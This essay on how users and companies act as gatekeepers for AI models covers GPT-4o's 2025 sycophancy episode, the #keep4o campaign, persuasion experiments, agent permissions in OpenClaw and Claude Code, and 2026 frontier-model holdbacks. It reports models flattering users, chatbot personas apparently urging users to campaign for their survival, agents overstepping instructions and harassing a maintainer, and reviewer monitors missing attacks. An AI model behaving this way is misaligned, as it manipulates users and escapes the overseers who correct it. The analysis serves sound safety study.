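OpenAI's directors and safety committee have a say over launches, but the company keeps changing its chatbot long afterward. GPT-4o appeared in ChatGPT in May 2024, and within a year OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Users' ratings helped determine how the model behaved, though users had no vote on the updates. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, then restored it within days in response to complaints from paying customers.

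### How approval became part of the training

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI starts with a model that can predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

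The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

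A made-up example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If approval counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The two tie at 40%, and above that the training rewards flattery even though users' tastes haven't changed.

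### The doubts that OpenAI set aside

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behavior. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on separate groups of users, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

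OpenAI had to weigh good test results against its testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the training. If those ratings skewed the training, they were likely to skew the tests in the same direction. The testers' judgment was more independent, but they could only advise.

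The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behavior even if the A/B tests looked good.

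User feedback therefore helped both cause and reveal the problem. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one answer just after reading it, but a person who has used a model for two days may notice that it agrees with everything. In its first statement about the problem, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time.

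### What a thumbs-up decides

When a user presses the thumbs-up button, OpenAI combines that rating with many others and uses them in training, which makes behavior people liked more common in the next version and behavior they disliked rarer. The user isn't deciding whether to release a model or how much it should flatter other people. A habit can survive this process without the model planning anything or having any information about the ratings.

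In the box game, the AI has to find an argument that persuades its gatekeeper. Training on ratings can reinforce whatever works on users through trial and error, with far more people than any one AI player could talk to. The resulting model may influence people very effectively even though nobody, including the model, intended it.

Still, OpenAI made every release decision in April. It chose to count the ratings, launched the update, and withdrew it four days after starting the rollout. Users had influence because the company treated their approval as a measure of quality.

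### Withdrawn and restored

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default model for the previous 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). At the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

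According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

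Subscribers got GPT-4o back, but not for every conversation. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who valued GPT-4o as a confidant could therefore lose it in the conversations where they wanted it most. Some OpenAI staff were hostile to the model. In November an employee who posts under the name roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". OpenAI kept offering it to subscribers for another three months.

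### What the campaigners wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and in about 13% they said they relied on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts included both, and most fitted none of the study's categories. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

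Many people also objected to having no choice. Of the posts that used coercive language such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such language, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

Wu studied a much larger sample of 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count toward two categories. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equal replacement in 28%.

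These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using a set of 200 posts on which five language models and one human researcher agreed moderately well. Neither study shows what most ChatGPT users thought, since both covered only people who posted under a campaign's hashtag. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each on average.

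Among the campaigners' posts that made a specific demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that asked it to restore or keep the model. Only 3.5% asked for ways to preserve GPT-4o or run it independently, for example by publishing its weights, which would have made a complete retirement impossible.

### The retirement that held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. For people who liked the older models' manner, OpenAI offered settings that made newer ones friendlier or more enthusiastic.

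The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is 500,000 people. The percentage also appears to cover all users, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, so the share among people who could choose the model must have been higher.

Users revolted again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Wu's data include more posts from around the February retirement than from August. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the amount of protest does not explain why the campaign succeeded in August and failed in February. In August OpenAI had just removed the model most people were using and could not know how many customers it might lose. By February it knew that few people still chose GPT-4o, and it considered its newer models good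 enough replacements. It had also given users two weeks' notice.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the developers' version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025.

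### Whether the model persuaded anyone

GPT-4o's users made the case to OpenAI's executives for bringing it back, and the executives responded to that demand. None of these accounts describes the model making its own case to them. But the users had spent months talking to the model, and what it told them may have created the demand. How far this counts as persuasion by the model depends on why the users wanted it back.

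The users may have been defending a product they liked. People had built working routines around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative, and subscribers had paid for a choice of models. Customers often object when a company removes something familiar, even if the replacement is better. Most people had moved to newer models by February, which also fits this explanation. The explanation fits less well with the language of bereavement in many of the posts. It also fits less well with Wu's finding that only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, since someone who has lost a useful tool would normally look for another one.

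Training GPT-4o for approval may also have led users to become attached to it, which nobody had planned. The April update shows that ratings could push the model toward telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted at the time that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Later that year, when discussing ChatGPT's safety, it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign as grief over a replaced model and cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to oppose its retirement.

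This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI had reversed the April update more than three months before the protests, so people were not campaigning for the most flattering version. To show that the ratings caused the attachment, someone would have to compare users of two versions, only one of which had learned from ratings, and neither Lai nor Wu could do that. People had also grieved for the companion apps Replika and Soulmate when their makers changed or closed them. Long, personal conversations may be enough to produce attachment, regardless of how the model was trained.

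GPT-4o may have encouraged its users to campaign for it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases of what the essay calls "Spiral Personas", characters that a chatbot adopts in conversation, often claiming to have woken up. Their users posted manifestos for them, shared prompts that would bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and saved text from which a character could be revived. Some also campaigned for AI rights. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and the number rose sharply at the start of April 2025, before the sycophantic update. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it spreads in this way and harms its user, for example by reinforcing delusions.

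Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return and doubts that this was just luck. The cases suggest that a chatbot's output can lead people to act on its behalf. However, Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and found few full conversations, so it is hard to tell how much the users had asked for. One reader replied that a chatbot reflects and amplifies its user's ideas, and that the user still takes the initiative. Another pointed out that OpenAI had not trained ChatGPT to make people spread its messages. Lopez also thinks the behavior most likely emerged mostly without a deliberate plan. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that the discussion of parasites has been mainly descriptive and asks what the idea would predict.

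The timing also counts against a campaign directed by the model. In August most users lost GPT-4o with little or no warning, so it could hardly have told them beforehand to protest. At most, earlier conversations had made them more willing to defend it. Subscribers had two weeks before the February retirement to discuss the decision with GPT-4o and ask it to help write their protests, but that campaign failed. Conversations in which GPT-4o urged people to protest without being prompted would be much better evidence. OpenAI may have such records, but users would have to find and publish their own.

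The first two explanations probably both hold, for different users and sometimes for the same one, since someone can depend on a model for work and also feel close to it. Like the visitors in Feynman's 2001 story, these users wanted access because they valued what the AI had given them. They also had more influence than Lemoine had with LaMDA, because they could cancel their subscriptions. Even so, Lopez is right to warn that future models will learn that such a campaign can work, because accounts of it are online, where developers collect training data.

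### How persuasive AI is in experiments

GPT-4o's users chose to talk to it, so it is hard to separate the model's influence from their own inclinations. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conversations at random. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which supported the project.

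In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information and offered most of the skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

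| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

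The AI's lead in the last row comes from a separate comparison within the second experiment. The debaters included four world champions. As coaching, they could practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

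The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

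In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A new £1 offer showed no lasting effect on donations.

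In a larger study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Signing a petition is closer to the #keep4o campaign than changing an opinion is, because the campaigners used petitions. Conversations dense with information changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to act.

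### What the experiments do not test

Neither set of experiments had an AI ask the person in charge of it to release it. The participants were members of the public whose opinions had no direct consequences, and the largest sum at stake in the donation experiment was £1. A person deciding on a release would know that they were talking to an AI and that it might benefit from their answer. They could also check its claims, consult colleagues or stop reading.

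Participants who initially disagreed with the proposal are a closer comparison for a gatekeeper who starts out opposed. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But many people have weakly held opinions on public policy, and a gatekeeper whose job is to prevent a disaster would presumably be harder to persuade.

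If the effect faded, a developer that still hosted the model could restrict it again, but anyone who had already published its weights could not.

The experiment with slower replies also suggests that a company could require a confined AI to write briefly and slowly to anyone with power over its release. This might make the AI no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater. But the company could hardly impose the same limits on a chatbot that it sells for long, quick answers.

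The experiments also don't reproduce what happened with GPT-4o. They measured single conversations, most under half an hour long, in which researchers had told the AI to persuade a stranger. GPT-4o's defenders had talked to it for months, knew that it was an AI and had mostly gone to it for help or company. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. A closer test would have two groups use different models for several months, with only one model trained on users' approval, and then ask each group to decide whether the developer should shut down the model they had used.

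## Users who give AI agents access to their computers and accounts

Users of AI agents have more power of their own than GPT-4o's users, who could protest but had to leave OpenAI to decide whether they got the model back. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. After a developer releases the model behind an agent, each user or firm still has to decide what the agent may read, run, send and spend. Some people decide once, in a settings file, while others answer a new request every few minutes.

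Deciding what an AI agent can access makes the user a gatekeeper, though the choice is less absolute than in the AI-box game. A user can let an agent see a calendar but not a bank account, and can withdraw that permission later.

### Why an AI that only advises loses customers

People predicted that users would give AI agents this access long before such products existed. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answered a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who had popularized the idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver choose whether to take it. Gwern replied that people would rather be driven to their destination than get directions.

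Speed gives users another reason to let an AI act. Suppose a person's checks take half the time a trading firm needs for each decision. Even an infinitely fast trading program would only double the speed of the firm's decisions. As the program gets faster, the person causes more of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them. The person's checks may also become less useful. Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of people and programs, where the human players' mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007.

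Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Critics answered that most of a language model's ability comes from training on a fixed body of text. Customers may prefer an AI that acts even if it is no more intelligent than one that advises, so this dispute matters less here.

One reader, who worked in high-frequency trading, agreed that an AI limited to advice was too restricted but said that trading programs act alone within very tight limits. Competition may push a firm to let an AI act without forcing the firm to give it full access. However, Gwern expected that people would differ and that "some will inevitably choose to use agents", which they can do without the agreement of more cautious users.

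### From plug-ins to OpenClaw

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could attempt a task without a new instruction at each step. Auto-GPT attracted a lot of attention but often got stuck. By 2025, large companies were offering their own agents. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* mentions OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and a feature that lets Anthropic's Claude use a computer.

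OpenClaw left far more of the decision to users. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine and connects to a language model the user chooses, such as Claude or one of DeepSeek's models. According to Fortune (2026), it can manage calendars, shop online, read files, write emails and send WhatsApp messages. Zvi's *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* quotes Rahul Sood, a user who pointed out that OpenClaw can run any command on the computer and use the browser where its owner is logged in to websites. By default it runs scheduled tasks every 30 minutes and doesn't ask before it acts. Sood thought the program was incredible and its security model frightening.

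OpenClaw spread quickly in late January 2026, drawing two million visitors and "millions of installations" within a few days, according to *Agents Unleashed*. By mid-February the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub (Willison 2026). Later that month, the Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.2 million weekly downloads of OpenClaw's main software package. None of these figures is a count of users, because one person may install a program several times, download every update or bookmark a project without running it.

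Gwern's economic argument explains only part of this enthusiasm. One user whom Zvi quotes joked about going from two emails a week to none by spending four hours a day and $100 on computing. Zvi thought automating one's life was great fun even for people who lost time doing it. Hobbyists like these adopt an agent because they want to see what it can do, and neither pressure from competitors nor persuasion by the agent is needed.

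*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* criticizes laboratories for hardly trying to box their AIs, but some OpenClaw users have boxed theirs. Hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to keep their agents on separate machines that the computers sold out. The reviewer for TweakTown's *OpenClaw* tested it on a device that held no sensitive information. This limits the damage an agent can do, but an agent can't answer its owner's email without access to it, so each useful task gives the owner a reason to grant a little more access.

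Steinberger said that OpenClaw was a free hobby project that needed careful setup and was "not meant for non-technical users", according to TechTarget. Non-technical users wanted it anyway, and by mid-February another company was advertising a version that required no technical skills. In August, OpenClaw released version 2.0, which had begun as an effort to make installation simpler. Microsoft's Satya Nadella compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a product based on it.

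### How often users say yes

The best data on these decisions come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic did not explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different users or kinds of request.

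Many users had also set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who used it through a text terminal had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off completely.

We can't tell from a 97% approval rate whether users are paying attention. Suppose they refuse only the bad requests they notice. They would approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad and they caught every one, which would make them excellent gatekeepers. They would also approve 97% if 15% were bad and they caught one in five, letting through 12 bad requests in every 100. Most programming requests are probably routine, so even careful users would approve most of them.

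Planting a bad request can show whether users approve requests because the requests are good or because they aren't paying attention. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. This decline is strong evidence of inattention, because the planted commands were dangerous throughout.

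The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Independent researchers could get evidence closer to real use by having experts review a random sample of requests that users had approved in their own work, and by measuring how long each user looked at a request before answering.

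Claude Code also shows users a plan before some larger tasks, and they reject 39% of these plans. Users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Still, the contrast suggests that people are more willing to think about one decision that affects a whole task than about many small ones.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted it more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those who had used it around ten times to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

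Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor Claude Code instead of approving its actions, and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that these users give it more freedom without intervening much more often. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users are watching, but not whether they would notice a dangerous command in time.

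The comparison also has a selection problem. People who distrusted Claude Code may have given up before their 750th session, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained even if nobody had changed their mind. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the increase comes from growing trust.

### A reviewer that can't read the AI's arguments

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI model reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code switches back automatically after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans.

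The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. In the AI-box game, by contrast, the gatekeeper has to listen to the AI, and a person may not be able to ignore a good argument after reading it.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Another 110 would have passed both checks. In an earlier test, auto mode's reviewer did slightly worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

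Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell.

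With auto mode, Anthropic takes back part of a decision it had left to users. Users can still change the setting, but a company that picks the default decides for everyone who never checks the setting.

### How firms use agents

Firms were still fairly cautious in early 2026, judging by Anthropic's study of 998,481 actions that its customers' agents had taken. Someone appeared to be supervising 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

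Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised actions may be lower than 73%. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, similarly found that the agents practitioners had put into regular use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Neither the survey nor Anthropic's data measures what share of all firms use agents, because Anthropic sees only its own customers and Pan and colleagues asked people who already worked with agents.

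Garner Health, a health technology company, has since made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because its engineers had grown so tired of requests that they were switching off the checks entirely. Employees may also install agents themselves while their managers believe the firm has not adopted any. TechTarget warns that a firm may not know what is happening on its systems if its staff install agents such as OpenClaw with full access.

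### The case for letting each user decide

Users know things about their own work that no regulator or developer does. For example, a programmer who has backed up a folder knows that an agent can safely rewrite it, even if the same access would be risky for someone without a backup. Most mistakes affect only the account of the user who granted access, so users have good reason to be careful. They can also start by granting a little access, learn from small errors and revoke access they regret granting. Automatic approval has risen gradually, as one would expect if users were doing this.

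Anthropic argues that regulators should not require users to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow users down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its experiment supports this, since a rule doesn't protect people if it leads them to approve many actions carelessly. A better rule would focus on the few actions that users can't undo.

Revoking access stops an agent's next action but can't recall a message it has already sent. Instructions can also fail. In February 2026, Summer Yue reported that her agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed the record of its work (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). At Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another uploaded an engineer's access credentials to an internal computer system. Both of these agents had permission to act but went further than their users intended.

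### People who never agreed, and errors that everyone shares

The defense is weakest when an agent affects people other than its owner. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an agent that apparently ran on OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had not given the agent access to anything, so he had no access to revoke. The same month, reporters found that a profile on a dating site for agents used a model's photographs without her consent.

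Privacy has the same problem, because a person's inbox contains other people's messages. Suppose 5% of people, chosen at random, let an agent read their email. Someone who emails 100 people then has a 99.4% chance of writing to at least one of them. The any-one rule applies to the sender, because one recipient's agent can read the messages sent to that recipient, however careful the other recipients are.

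Errors can also affect many users at once. Suppose a million people use agents, and each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a serious error each day. If the errors are independent, about 100 people are affected each day, and developers soon hear about it. If a single flaw instead makes every agent fail at the same time, with the same daily odds, the failure happens about once every 27 years on average and affects all million people. The average number of people affected per day is the same, but there are no smaller accidents for anyone to learn from first.

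Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Their users make different choices, but many rely on the same few models, and an automatic reviewer adds another shared component. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, auto mode's reviewer still missed 7% of artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. An attacker who found one of the remaining gaps could try it on every customer. In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode succeeded. Even if all the attempts were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, or 4,000 successes in a million attempts.

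A developer that hosts its agent can fix such a flaw for everyone or switch the agent off, but nobody can do this for OpenClaw because it runs on its users' machines. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments were trying to build an industry around it. A company such as Anthropic could refuse to let OpenClaw use its models, but users could connect it to an open-weights model instead.

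## Claude Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra: frontier models held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back new frontier models that customers would have paid for, and Anthropic also delayed training its next model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Both companies had written policies for such decisions, which allowed them to consider their competitors' behavior.

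### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In the early versions, the company pledged not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge.

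Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

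Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the danger Anthropic cited as its reason for the change. Close races are normal. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The first promise resembles a result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which only the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway.

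People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The commenter added that the views of Anthropic's leaders were what really mattered, because they would change the policy if they did not think a pause was a good idea.

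According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still promises some precautions regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping at least its existing protections on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore went slightly too far when he concluded, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". But the remaining promises are mostly about how Anthropic protects a model rather than whether it delays one.

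In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version, it wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when its promises did not require it. Anthropic may therefore pause in a close race, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic makes the decision internally. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves relevant training and release decisions. The chief executive and this officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission.

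### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Unlike Anthropic's promises, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

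These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they let the least careful company lower the others' standards. Suppose two developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a third releases a similar model with safeguards that score 3. If both careful developers follow OpenAI's rule, they can drop to 4 and still be more careful than the third. Each may conclude that doing so adds little to the overall risk, because a dangerous system is already available. OpenAI used similar reasoning about its open-weight models.

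OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the decision, but a board committee can halt a release.

OpenAI also decided to handle the risk of persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework's release requirements therefore apply to models that are dangerous in biology, chemistry, hacking or improving AI, but not to a model that is dangerous only because it is persuasive.

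### Four months of holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected companies, because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

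Going by these dates, no customer had access for about two months, and access was limited for about two months after that. The full delay was about as long as the gap between the best open and closed models that spring. Amodei's estimate of the cost is plausible, but he made it months later, while defending the company's record.

Limited access also raised questions about whom Anthropic trusted. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum discussion, includes the complaint that the chosen companies were "among our biggest potential customers". A large company may be both a good customer and a responsible user, so the choice does not show which reason mattered more. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. If the group did not get the weights, this was less serious than the LLaMA leak.

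Fable 5 went offline for about 18 days after its release. This was restraint only if Anthropic chose it. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

### OpenAI releases one Astra and holds back the next

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Under the framework, a model at the lower level, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

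*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that rewrites its rules just before it must apply them to a model can make the rules fit the model. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and the extra monitoring was a real expense.

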